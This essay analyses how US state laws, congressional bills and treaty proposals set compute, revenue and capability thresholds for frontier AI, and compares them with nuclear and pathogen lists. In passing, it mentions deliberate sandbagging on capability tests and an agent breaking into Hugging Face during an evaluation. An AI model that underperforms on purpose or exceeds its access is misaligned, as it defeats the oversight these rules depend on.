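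New York rewrote its thresholds before its law took effect. An article in the National Law Review describes an earlier definition that required both 10^26 FLOP and a computing cost above $100 million. That definition also covered models made by knowledge distillation, which means training a smaller model on the output of a larger one. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* drops the cost test and the reference to distillation, and uses California's definitions almost word for word. A company that distils a rival's model with 10^24 FLOP of its own computing is now outside the Act, however much of the larger model's ability it copies.

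One clause in New York's RAISE Act resembles a licensing rule but doesn't require developers to wait for approval. A large frontier developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file, and it must also pay a share of the regulator's costs. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact people, but not the model's capabilities. The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that the state has opened its online portal and that large developers must register by 1 January 2027, when the law takes effect.

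The Illinois law also takes effect on that date. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Latham & Watkins, in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, calls the law's threshold definitions "materially identical" to those of the other two states. The engrossed text of the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a similar filing, renewed yearly. A company with more than $500 million in revenue that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day.

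In both states a public office must regularly recommend updates to the law, starting in January 2028 in New York and January 2029 in Illinois. New York's new office within the Department of Financial Services can also make rules, but the statute sets the 10^26 and $500 million thresholds, so changing them would presumably require a vote of the legislature. None of the three states has changed its figures since its final law passed.

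Utah nearly became the fourth. A bill there used the same two numbers and passed a House committee without dissent. It failed in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

### Bills in Congress

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would set up a Department of Energy testing programme for systems trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Developers would have to take part before releasing such a system, and anyone who released one without taking part would be fined at least $1 million a day. This is close to a licence to release, but developers would only have to cooperate with the tests, whatever the results.

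The Energy Secretary could propose a new definition of the systems covered, but it would take effect only after Congress passed a joint resolution, which needs a majority in both chambers and the president's signature. This would give Congress firm control over the programme's scope, but correcting the definition would be about as slow as passing a new law.

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would give an official more freedom, but only in one direction. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026. According to the bill text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a frontier model is again one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers above that figure fall into three tiers, according to their finances over the previous 36 months:

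- All frontier developers would publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents.
- Developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending would also publish a safety framework, register with the Commerce Department and undergo a yearly audit.
- Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending would also hire an independent organisation to assess their safety measures continuously.

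The licence in the bill is for those independent organisations. The Commerce Department would have to approve their methods and could revoke a licence if advances in technology made the methods obsolete. Developers could start and continue training without permission, but the Commerce Secretary could order any frontier developer to suspend the training, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and renewal would require a fresh finding.

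A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, but could not lower them. The official would have to review them at least every two years and publish the reasoning. Under the bill, the official must also set each threshold so that it covers the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking account of advances in algorithms. That requirement can conflict with the ban on lowering thresholds. If better algorithms made it possible to build an equally dangerous model with 3×10^25 FLOP, the official would need a lower compute threshold to cover it but could not set one. The ban protects smaller companies from an agency that keeps extending its reach, and lets developers below the thresholds plan with some certainty. But if a threshold were too high, which is more dangerous than too low, only Congress could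 correct it.

In early December the bill's future was unclear. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that it was referred to two House committees on the day it was introduced. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, and Trahan is now rewriting the bill, perhaps without Obernolte's support. Her new version would add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. That trigger depends on how a company develops its models, so it could apply regardless of how much compute the company used. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would let stricter state laws survive, whereas the original bill would have blocked new state duties in the same areas. She had not released the full text by the end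 of the month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

Anthropic has shared its own draft bill with members of Congress. The law firm Baker Botts, in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), describes it as an early, private draft based on a framework the company published in June. The framework would cover developers of very large models whose AI revenue exceeds $500 million a year or whose AI research spending exceeds $1 billion a year. The government could stop a model only if it persuaded a federal judge in Washington that the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of mass casualties or of more than $1 billion in damage.

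The size tests would treat the same company differently. The table below applies them to three invented companies, each of which has trained a model far above 10^26 FLOP and earns all its revenue from AI.

| Company | California, New York and Illinois | FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up in its first year: no revenue, $2 billion of AI spending | lighter duties | lowest tier | covered |
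| Mid-sized developer: $300 million revenue and $400 million AI spending in each of the last three years | lighter duties | middle tier | not covered |
| Established developer: $3 billion revenue and $4 billion AI spending in each of the last three years | full duties | top tier | covered |

The start-up avoids the state laws' heavier duties, which depend only on revenue, and the FRONTIER Act's higher tiers, which require a developer to meet both the revenue and spending tests. Anthropic's framework covers it because meeting either test is enough. The mid-sized developer is in the opposite position because its spending reaches $1 billion over three years but not in any single year.

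A third bipartisan bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, sets its thresholds in dollars. Representative Ted Lieu introduced it on the same day as the FRONTIER Act, and it would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) gives its two tests: training must have cost more than $100 million in computing at US cloud prices, and an operator offering the system to others must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

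By day 116 the example run has used about 70 million chip-hours, so it would meet the $100 million cost threshold only if cloud companies charged more than about $1.44 per chip-hour. If prices fall, $100 million buys more operations, and the threshold rises in FLOP without any decision by a regulator. Cheaper computing would then take a model out of the rule's scope without making it any less capable.

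Lieu introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during an internal evaluation. Under the bill's definitions, an incident counts only if it happens outside structured testing and involves a system the company offers to others. The agent was running in a test, on a model that OpenAI had not released, so the bill's trigger might not have covered the event that prompted it.

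No federal proposal for mandatory rules on frontier models had become law by late November, according to Tam. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

### Licences for companies

Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposed National AI Charter Act would license AI companies themselves. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes a system modelled on national bank supervision. Congress would decide whether to charter any AI company valued at $1 billion or more, and a new federal authority would decide on smaller ones. Companies would have to renew their charters every ten years, and high-risk systems would need separate approval before release.

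Jayapal's framework avoids the problem of counting FLOP, because an AI company would need a charter whatever its models could do and however it trained them. But the framework does not define an AI company, so it is unclear whether a bank that trains its own fraud detection software would need a charter. Jayapal published the framework on 1 October 2026 and had not introduced it as a bill by the end of November.

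### Registering chips

The closest AI equivalent of registering a listed germ is registering chips.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty led by the United States and China. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to stop the development of AI that surpasses humans. Anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s would have to register it and accept monitoring. The treaty would convert other chips into H100-equivalents according to their power, much as the nuclear rules add up uranium and plutonium as fractions of a limit. Sixteen H100s fit into two standard servers, so the rule would reach many universities and medium-sized companies.

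The treaty would also ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. The 25,000-chip run would pass that figure on its second day. A cluster of 16 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation would need about five years:

16 × 10^15 × 0.40 = 6.4×10^15 FLOP/s

10^24 ÷ 6.4×10^15 ≈ 1.6×10^8 seconds, or about five years

The possession threshold is therefore low enough that a single unregistered holder could hardly exceed the training limit. It resembles the 350-gram line for uranium-235 in this, and it has the same weakness, which is that several holders below the threshold can combine what they have. They could each keep 15 chips and train a model together over the internet, so inspectors would have to look for this cooperation as well as for large clusters.

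Few people need plutonium, but the chips used to train frontier models are also used to forecast the weather, recommend films and answer customers' questions. A register of clusters would include a great many used for harmless work, so the treaty would depend on monitoring what owners do with their chips as well as knowing where the chips are.

*Keep the Future Human* (2025), by Anthony Aguirre, proposes much higher limits. Aguirre is a physicist who directs the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. He would cap training at 10^27 FLOP and the running of a model at 10^20 FLOP/s. The 25,000 chips would need more than three years to reach the training cap, and their peak speed is only a quarter of the cap on running a model. Developers could not apply for permission to exceed these caps, and Aguirre would also require licences for some systems below them.

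The rate cap is unusual because it applies to inference compute, which the American state laws leave out. A company can often get better answers from a finished model by letting it work longer on each question or running many copies at once. Neither adds to the training total, but both would count towards Aguirre's rate. Executive Order 14110 used the same figure for clusters, but it only required owners to report a cluster of that size, whereas Aguirre would forbid anyone to run a model at that speed.

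### How a capability threshold is worded

The state laws use compute and revenue to decide which companies have duties, but they also require large frontier developers to describe the thresholds they use to judge whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". These developers have to turn the statutory definition of catastrophic risk into something they can test. The statutes define it as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk counts only if the model would contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control.

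The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. For biological and chemical weapons, a model reaches High if it can give "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to a novice that enables them to create a known threat. A novice is anyone with a basic technical background in the subject, so help that only an experienced virologist could use would not count at this level. Designing new agents falls under Critical, because High covers only known threats. Assistance is counterfactual if it goes beyond what the novice could have done with the tools available in 2021.

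The fixed year prevents the baseline from drifting. If OpenAI compared each model with whatever was available at the time, a new model might seem to add very little to the previous one, and capabilities could increase greatly over many models without any single model reaching the threshold.

For cyberattacks, the Critical level describes a model that can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI also tracks how far models speed up its own research. One sign of the Critical level there is an improvement equal to a whole generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained over several months. That is easier to measure than "meaningful" assistance, but OpenAI could confirm it only after months of acceleration, so the framework adds an earlier sign, a system that outperforms human research scientists.

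The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that applied during 2025 sets a similar threshold, but for radiological and nuclear weapons as well as biological and chemical ones. A model reaches it if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to create or obtain such weapons and use them. OpenAI's threshold is about creating a weapon, so a model that helps a novice to grow a pathogen but not to spread it might reach OpenAI's threshold but not Anthropic's.

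"Meaningful" and "significantly" have no units, so two evaluators may agree on the facts and still disagree about whether a model's help was significant. A nuclear inspector and a laboratory manager who disagree about 350 grams can weigh the material again. Companies use tests to decide whether a model's help is significant, so a capability threshold also depends on proxies.

Under OpenAI's framework, a model at the High level needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development. These requirements resemble a licence to release and a licence to continue training, except that the company itself gives the permission.

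Some members of Congress want to write capability criteria directly into law. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Sanders and Representative Casar, would forbid the release of superintelligence. Its criteria include the ability to accelerate AI research, break into secured systems and keep operating when a human tries to shut the system down, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a federal agency existed to oversee it.

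Under current laws, companies set their own capability thresholds and can revise them. A large developer in California that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but no public official has to approve the change.

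## Theoretical arguments about fixed lines

A company can change its own capability threshold, but the 10^26 figure in the state laws changes only when a legislature votes to change it. Until then, the technology advances and developers learn to plan around the figure.

### Proxies that stop working

A speed limit of 55 miles an hour forbids some safe driving and allows some dangerous driving, but drivers and police can apply it far more easily than an order to drive safely. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, takes this example from the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer. Lawmakers are often right to accept some mismatch between a rule and its purpose. The article is about cases where the mismatch becomes so large that the rule stops serving its purpose, which it calls governance misspecification.

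American export controls on supercomputers failed in this way. They were meant to keep powerful computers out of countries that might use them to design missiles or nuclear weapons. In 1991 the government defined a supercomputer as any machine that could exceed 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Commercial computers soon became that fast, and foreign manufacturers sold them too, so American companies lost sales to them because of the controls. The Clinton administration raised the threshold to 1,500 MTOPS in 1994, 7,000 in 1996 and 12,300 in 1999, then three more times in 2000, ending at 85,000. The threshold rose 436-fold in nine years, doubling about once a year.

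In the late 1990s, engineers linked large numbers of ordinary computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers. Raising the threshold could not solve this problem, because a buyer could purchase machines below any plausible threshold and join them together. The speed of a single machine was no longer a good guide to what its owner could compute, yet the government kept using that measure until 2006. According to the article, the controls were badly misspecified for nearly seven years.

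Either the number or the metric in a compute threshold for AI could become outdated. The number becomes outdated if developers learn to build the same model with less compute. The metric becomes outdated if training compute no longer predicts ability, for example because developers get most of their gains from inference compute. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned, therefore recommends a mechanism for replacing metrics as well as updating values. The FRONTIER Act would allow only increases to the number.

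*The Governance Misspecification Problem* recommends avoiding proxies where possible, and cites the Sherman Antitrust Act, which declares contracts in restraint of trade illegal. That approach would be hard to copy in a licensing law, because a developer has to know before training whether it needs permission. The article's advice to write the rule's purpose into the text, review the rule regularly and update it quickly is easier to follow, though it warns that agencies often treat reviews as a formality. American agencies must also normally take public comments on a new rule and then wait 30 days, although they can sometimes put a rule into force first and take comments later. The Commerce Department did this in October 2023, when it tightened its controls on AI chips less than a week after announcing the change. Agencies cannot do this where a statute sets the threshold, as in the three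 states.

The article's historical cases are all failures, so they show how a proxy goes wrong but not how often. The article concedes that it has not compared new technologies with other fields. It also accepts that a measure such as compute was almost certainly necessary for the reporting rules in Executive Order 14110. The open question is how quickly such a number goes out of date.

### Efficiency, spending and the same 10^26

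Suppose that a particular ability, such as finding and attacking unknown software flaws, takes F operations of training today, and that better methods divide the requirement by a factor g every year. After n years the ability takes:

F / g^n

If F is 10^26 and g is 3, a round figure close to what researchers have measured, the requirement falls to 3.3×10^25 after one year and to 10^26 ÷ 9 ≈ 1.1×10^25 after two. About five weeks later it drops below the European threshold of 10^25. If legislators chose 10^26 because they thought models became dangerous at that level, after two years their law would not cover an equally dangerous model trained with a ninth of the compute.

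Developers are also spending more, and each dollar buys more computing. Heim and Koessler report that the compute used to train notable models has grown about fourfold a year since 2010, and that the computing per dollar from AI chips doubles roughly every 2.1 years. Using optimistic assumptions about rental prices, they estimate that the compute for a 10^26 FLOP training run cost $70 million in 2024. The table projects these rates forward, with g set to 3, from a year in which the largest run uses exactly 10^26 FLOP.

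| Year | Largest training run | Cost of a 10^26 run | Compute for the ability that took 10^26 in year 0 | Cost of that ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | $70 million | 10^26 | $70 million |
| 1 | 4×10^26 | $50 million | 3.3×10^25 | $17 million |
| 2 | 1.6×10^27 | $36 million | 1.1×10^25 | $4 million |
| 3 | 6.4×10^27 | $26 million | 3.7×10^24 | $1 million |

By year 3, a run of 10^26 is a sixty-fourth of the size of the largest, and many companies can afford one. The threshold then covers many ordinary, harmless models. But a model with the ability that worried the legislators costs about $1 million to train and needs only a twenty-seventh of the threshold compute, so the law misses it.

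*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts how many models a fixed compute threshold will cover. Its median projection for the end of 2028 is 81 models above 10^26 FLOP and 165 above 10^25 FLOP, with the number rising faster each year.

No single adjustment corrects both errors. If a regulator divided the threshold by three every year, it would keep up with the falling compute needed for the original ability, but by year 3 it would supervise anyone with $1 million to spend on a training run, including university departments. If the threshold instead rose with the largest runs, it would cover only a few companies. Heim and Koessler describe a threshold set automatically at a tenth of the largest run. In year 3 that would be 6.4×10^26, more than 170 times the compute that the original ability would then require.

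The EU has not chosen between these directions. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that the AI Act lets the Commission update its compute threshold but contains no formula for doing so. It cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise the threshold to 10^26 and review it periodically, which would cover fewer ordinary models but miss a larger number of capable ones.

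Whether it is worse for a fixed compute threshold to become too high or too low depends on whether an ability stays dangerous once it is common. A model that could coach a novice through growing and spreading a pathogen would remain dangerous however many similar models existed, which is a reason to lower the threshold. Skill at finding software flaws may become less dangerous if software companies use the same models to fix the flaws first. Heim and Koessler therefore argue that a threshold should fall no faster than efficiency improves. They also separate efficiency from price. Cheaper chips bring more companies above the threshold but don't make a model trained with 10^26 FLOP any more dangerous, so a regulator who raises the threshold to spare those companies accepts more risk.

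Another option is to set the threshold in effective compute, which multiplies the operations used by the gain from better methods. A 10^26 run in year 2 would then count as 9×10^26 in year-0 terms, and the threshold would not need lowering every year. But someone would have to measure g, and its value depends on the performance test used. Developers also regard their efficiency gains as trade secrets. Heim and Koessler recommend that regulators not use effective compute for now.

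The remaining option is to review thresholds often. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) recommends doing so at least once a year, and mentions that American law requires the select agent list to be reviewed at least every two years. If g is 3, a threshold that matched a given ability on the day of its review would be three times too high after one year and nine times too high after two.

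### Critical mass and the uranium analogy

Nuclear regulators do not have this problem, because physics fixes the critical mass. A bare sphere of pure uranium-235 becomes critical at about 50 kilograms. When the uranium is dissolved in water under ideal conditions, about 800 grams is enough. The 350-gram limit for state licences is less than half that amount. Engineers worked out both critical masses in the early decades of nuclear power, and no later discovery has made uranium-235 more fissile. Better weapon designs have needed less material because compressing the metal lowers its critical mass, but there is a limit to how far explosives can compress it. Any given AI ability must also require some minimum amount of compute, but nobody knows what it is.

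Even so, Sastry and colleagues find enough in common between the two technologies to compare them at length. Uranium is mined, milled and enriched into reactor fuel or weapon material. In AI, factories turn raw materials into chips, which developers use to train models. Both processes are slow and expensive, and their products have peaceful and harmful uses. Officials can also count something at certain stages of each process. But some steps in chipmaking depend on a single company, whereas each dual-use good that nuclear exporting countries jointly control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

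Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that a chip corresponds to a centrifuge, the machine that enriches uranium, and not to the uranium itself. FLOP then correspond to the work that centrifuges do, which the nuclear industry counts in separative work units. The separative work needed for a kilogram of weapon-grade uranium depends only on the composition of the uranium that goes in and of the waste that comes out, so a better centrifuge does the same amount of work more cheaply. Better training methods, however, reduce the number of FLOP needed to reach a given capability, which is why compute thresholds become outdated.

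The finished model corresponds to the enriched uranium, and Sastry and colleagues see a significant limitation in this comparison. A country that obtains a bomb design still needs the material, which is harder to get. Someone who downloads a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, has the model's capabilities without needing the training compute. Chips are also harder to detect at a border because they give off no radiation.

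Copying also makes the theft of model weights harder for inspectors to detect. Nuclear accounting depends on the fact that a fuel plant that ships a kilogram of uranium has a kilogram less. A developer whose weights have been copied still has all of them, so the inventory difference would be zero after a theft. In that respect weights are more like the viruses on the select agent list, which have no minimum regulated quantity because they multiply.

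Sastry and colleagues still find the nuclear record encouraging, because no terrorist has ever used a nuclear weapon and few countries have built them. They add that governments developed the controls over decades, largely in response to crises.

### Why a costly duty pushes runs below the line

A developer can also respond to the threshold itself, and a simple model shows when it would. Suppose that each tenfold increase in training compute adds b dollars to what a model is worth to its developer, and that complying with the rule costs K dollars for any run above the threshold T. A developer that planned a run of C operations, somewhat above T, can comply or can cut the run back to T. Cutting back costs it:

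b × log10(C/T)

It will cut back if this loss is smaller than K, which is true of every planned run up to:

T × 10^(K/b)

If b is $200 million and compliance costs $20 million, K/b is 0.1 and the limit is 1.26T. The company with 25,000 chips would then stop on day 116, just short of 10^26, if it had planned a run of up to about 146 days. If compliance costs $100 million instead, K/b is 0.5 and the limit is 3.2T, so the company would cut back even a run planned for a year. A reporting duty that costs $2 million would affect only runs planned to exceed the threshold by up to about 2 per cent.

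A heavy licence therefore produces much more avoidance than a light duty to report. Its cost includes delay as well as paperwork, and a developer that waits three months for approval may lose more in sales than it pays its lawyers. If planned runs were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between T and 10T, developers would cut back a share K/b of them: 1 per cent under the reporting duty, 10 per cent if K/b is 0.1 and half if it is 0.5.

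The model probably understates avoidance because it leaves out the money a developer saves by renting fewer chips. A developer that planned its most profitable run loses little by making it slightly smaller, since the last chips earn barely more than they cost. If every operation costs the same, including this saving moves the limits to about 2.1T at K/b = 0.1 and 7.5T at K/b = 0.5.

The value of b also varies between developers. A company competing to have the best model may value a tenfold increase at billions of dollars, in which case even a $100 million licence would hardly affect its plans. Most avoidance would come from developers a little behind the leaders.

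A smaller run gives a weaker model, as Heim and Koessler point out, but the loss is temporary. With g at 3, better methods make up for a cut from 1.26T to T in about two and a half months, and for a cut from 3.2T to T in just over a year. The safety effect of an unchanged threshold is therefore to delay the capability by roughly that long.

Heim and Koessler describe such efficiency gains as natural progress, not circumvention. That distinction is hard to maintain once a rule rewards efficiency. Developers already have strong reasons to use less compute, so the rule may add little incentive when K is small. When K is large, however, the money saved by avoiding it would help to pay for research into training the same model below the threshold.

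Capability thresholds are open to an easier form of avoidance, because a developer may be able to lower a model's score without reducing its ability. Heim and Koessler warn that companies could choose favourable tests or have a model deliberately underperform (sandbagging). The developer then loses almost nothing, so even a modest K makes avoidance worthwhile unless an outsider runs the tests. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues more broadly that any metric gets worse once people optimise for it. It argues that replacing each compromised test with a better one treats only the symptom, and that oversight bodies need ways to notice when their own instruments are failing.

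### Compute as a first filter

Some critics doubt that training compute is a useful measure, wherever the threshold is set. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, calls the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing". She also argues that policymakers overestimate how well anyone can predict which abilities appear at which scale. If she is right, choosing a better threshold or reviewing it faster would not make the approach work.

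Sara Hooker led the research laboratory of Cohere, an AI developer that compute thresholds could affect. Cohere's policy paper *The Limits of Thresholds* draws on her essay but is less sweeping. In it, Cohere asks policymakers to consider thresholds that move, clearer rules for counting FLOP and other ways of choosing which models to examine. Cohere also warns that threshold rules could draw safety staff away from harms that AI already causes. In *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, an article in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, the policy analyst Dean Ball likewise doubts that compute thresholds will stay useful for long.

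Heim and Koessler accept much of the criticism. Compute predicts a model's loss (a measure of its errors on text or other data), loss predicts capability, and capability predicts risk, but each of these links is imperfect. If each had a correlation of 0.8 and the errors were independent, the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.8³, or about 0.51, which is much better than guessing but far too weak to determine whether a particular model is safe.

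In reply to Hooker, they say they think she overlooks a threshold's role as a first filter, which only has to pick out the models that deserve a closer look and spare everyone else the expense. A cruder proxy should trigger lighter duties that are easier to reverse. A developer above the threshold would notify the regulator, test its model and take precautions such as guarding the weights, and could drop any precaution that tests showed to be unnecessary. Similarly, the US Environmental Protection Agency carries out a full ecological risk assessment only where contamination exceeds a set concentration. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, also from the Institute for Law & AI, likewise treats a threshold as a trigger for scrutiny and calls for a mechanism to update it.

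The avoidance model supports this view, because light duties keep K small and give developers little reason to cut back. The model gives much less support to a licence to train. Only compute is known before training begins, so such a licence would attach the heaviest duty to the crudest proxy. Heim and Koessler allow stricter duties where a threshold is high enough to affect only a handful of rich companies, but at the growth rates in the table, a fixed threshold would reach beyond that group within a few years.

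Using a threshold as a filter also means that later testing cannot catch dangerous models below it. If developers release ten dangerous models in a year and eight are above the threshold, even perfect tests would miss the other two because nobody would run the tests on them. The European Commission's power to designate models below 10^25 is one remedy, provided that someone alerts the Commission to them.

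### Thresholds for risk, or for companies

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, describe an alternative to these proxies for risk, which is to state directly how much risk is too much. A risk threshold might require, for example, that a model not raise the chance of cybercriminals causing a given amount of economic damage by more than a set number of percentage points. The three consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds. A risk threshold also would not go out of date as training became more efficient, because it does not mention training.

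Risk is difficult to estimate. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, warns against copying industries that have long experience of estimating it. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for instance, requires that failures which would prevent an aircraft from flying and landing safely have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. Engineers can support this figure with failure rates for individual parts. If two independent systems each fail about once in 32,000 hours, both fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. Nobody has comparable rates for the ways a criminal might use a chatbot.

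Suppose the permitted increase in risk were two percentage points, and one expert estimated an increase of half a point while another estimated five. Neither the developer nor an inspector could determine whether a licence was needed. Heim and Koessler conclude that risk estimates should for now inform decisions but not determine them. A risk threshold could still provide the explicit purpose that *The Governance Misspecification Problem* recommends for compute and capability thresholds, so that regulators would know when to move them.

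Ball and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan would regulate companies instead of models. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), they propose a trigger based on the developer, such as its annual spending on AI research and development. They argue that much of the danger depends on how well a company protects its model weights and what it does with powerful models internally before any release. A rule for companies can address that behaviour without first specifying which models count, and it continues to apply when developers shift their effort from large training runs to other methods.

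A spending threshold would also be harder to avoid. A developer can escape a compute threshold by cutting one run short, but to escape a spending threshold it has to shrink its whole research programme. In the model, b is much larger, so K/b is smaller. A company could try to divide its research among several subsidiaries, but California's rule on affiliates already prevents companies from doing this with revenue.

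Heim and Koessler value compute as a trigger partly because it places the burden on developers that can afford it, but a company trigger does this more reliably. As chips get cheaper, a 10^26 threshold applies to smaller and smaller companies, whereas a spending threshold keeps to large ones unless inflation erodes it. But a spending threshold could also cover a big company whose AI research poses little danger, such as one that spends heavily on recommending films.

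Its main gap is that it can miss developers who reach an ability later. The companies that spend the most are likely to reach a new ability first, so they are the right ones to watch at that stage. At the rates in the table, a developer could reach the same ability three years later with a $1 million training run, far below the spending thresholds of $1 billion or more in the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's framework. Someone who fine-tuned published weights might spend even less. If the ability were still dangerous by then, a law that covered only large companies would not apply to either of them.

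## How long the nuclear and pathogen lists took to change

A yearly review would keep a compute threshold roughly in step with the technology, but no compute threshold has been law long enough for us to know whether officials keep to such a schedule. The nuclear and pathogen lists are decades old, and the agencies that maintain them publish dated notices of changes.

The regulatory lag in the table runs from the date a danger became public knowledge to the date the rule took effect. For a natural virus, the first date is that of its first scientific description. Choosing these dates involves some judgement.

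| Item | Danger known | Rule in force | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator-made radioactive material | 1954 at the latest | November 2007 | at least 53 years |
| Neptunium-237 and americium-241 | November 1998 | not listed | 28 years so far |
| SARS virus | spring 2003 | December 2012 | over 9 years |
| Chapare virus | 2008 | December 2012 | over 4 years |
| Lujo virus | 2009 | December 2012 | over 3 years |
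| Reconstructed 1918 influenza virus | October 2005 | October 2005 | about 2 weeks |
| SARS-CoV/SARS-CoV-2 chimeric viruses | January 2020 at the earliest | November 2021 | at most 22 months |

The lags could reasonably be counted from other dates. Chapare virus caused an outbreak in Bolivia around the start of 2004, and counting from then would double its lag to about nine years. Nobody could have made the chimeric viruses before scientists identified the Covid-19 virus in January 2020.

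### Bomb materials outside the definition

By July 2023, 69 years after the Atomic Energy Act, the NRC had not used its power to add materials to the definition of special nuclear material.

Two candidates, neptunium-237 and americium-241, have been in public view since the late 1990s. Both form in reactor fuel. In November 1998 the US Department of Energy declassified the fact that they could be used to make nuclear explosives. Nuclear Monitor's *Nuclear weapons from nuclear waste* (1999) reports warnings about them from David Albright, head of the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington. Albright said there was a strong feeling within the nuclear establishment that the United States and France had already tested explosives containing neptunium.

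Albright put the world's stock of the two elements at more than 80 tonnes, growing by about 10 tonnes a year. His institute later estimated 140 tonnes, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Tonnes of Fun* (2005). Much of this material is mixed into used fuel and waste, and would have to be separated before anyone could make a bomb from it. Albright worried that a civilian plant could separate it while fully complying with international rules, because inspectors did not count either element.

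Those inspectors work for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Shea, then an IAEA official, explains which materials the checks cover in *Reconciling IAEA Safeguards Requirements in a Treaty* (1999). The agency's Statute names plutonium-239, uranium-233 and enriched uranium, and lets the Board of Governors add others, much as the American law lets the NRC do.

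In September 1999 the Board decided against adding neptunium or americium to the list. It considered them a smaller risk than plutonium or enriched uranium, and set up voluntary arrangements under which countries report on separated neptunium. The Board meets several times a year and could have added them within months, so procedure does not explain the delay. Cost may have played a part, because listing them would have extended inspections in all the countries with full safeguards agreements, and Shea notes that the agency's budget had not grown for more than ten years.

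The 28 years in the table therefore reflect a decision by the Board as much as a delay. The definition has fallen behind only if the Board was wrong about the risk. In that case, an open clause that lets regulators add materials quickly did not help, because nobody used it.

The United States regulates neptunium and americium made in reactors as byproduct material, so a holder generally needs a licence, with exemptions for products such as household smoke detectors, which contain a little americium. But the byproduct rules deal mainly with radiation. Neptunium does not count towards the total that decides whether a site holds a formula quantity and needs an armed response force.

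Federal regulation of radioactive isotopes made in particle accelerators was delayed mainly because the regulator lacked authority over them. Accelerators produce these isotopes, many of them for medical scans, without using uranium or a reactor. The 1954 Act had no class for them, so the states regulated them, some more strictly than others. Congress added them to the byproduct class 51 years later, through the Energy Policy Act of August 2005, when officials were worried about terrorists spreading radioactive material with ordinary explosives. The NRC's rules took effect in November 2007, a little over two years after it gained the authority.

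### Nine years for the SARS virus

The SARS outbreak of 2002 and 2003 reached 29 countries, infected more than 8,000 people and killed 774, according to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC, 2012). CDC, the part of HHS that runs the human side of the select agent program, proposed listing the virus in July 2009, just over six years after scientists had identified it.

All ten comments on that proposal opposed it. They came from universities, public health laboratories, companies and government facilities, which argued that the cost and paperwork would keep experts away from important work. By then the virus had stopped circulating, and most cases reported since the outbreak were in laboratory workers or people close to them. CDC counted at least 13 such infections, seven of them in contacts of the first person infected.

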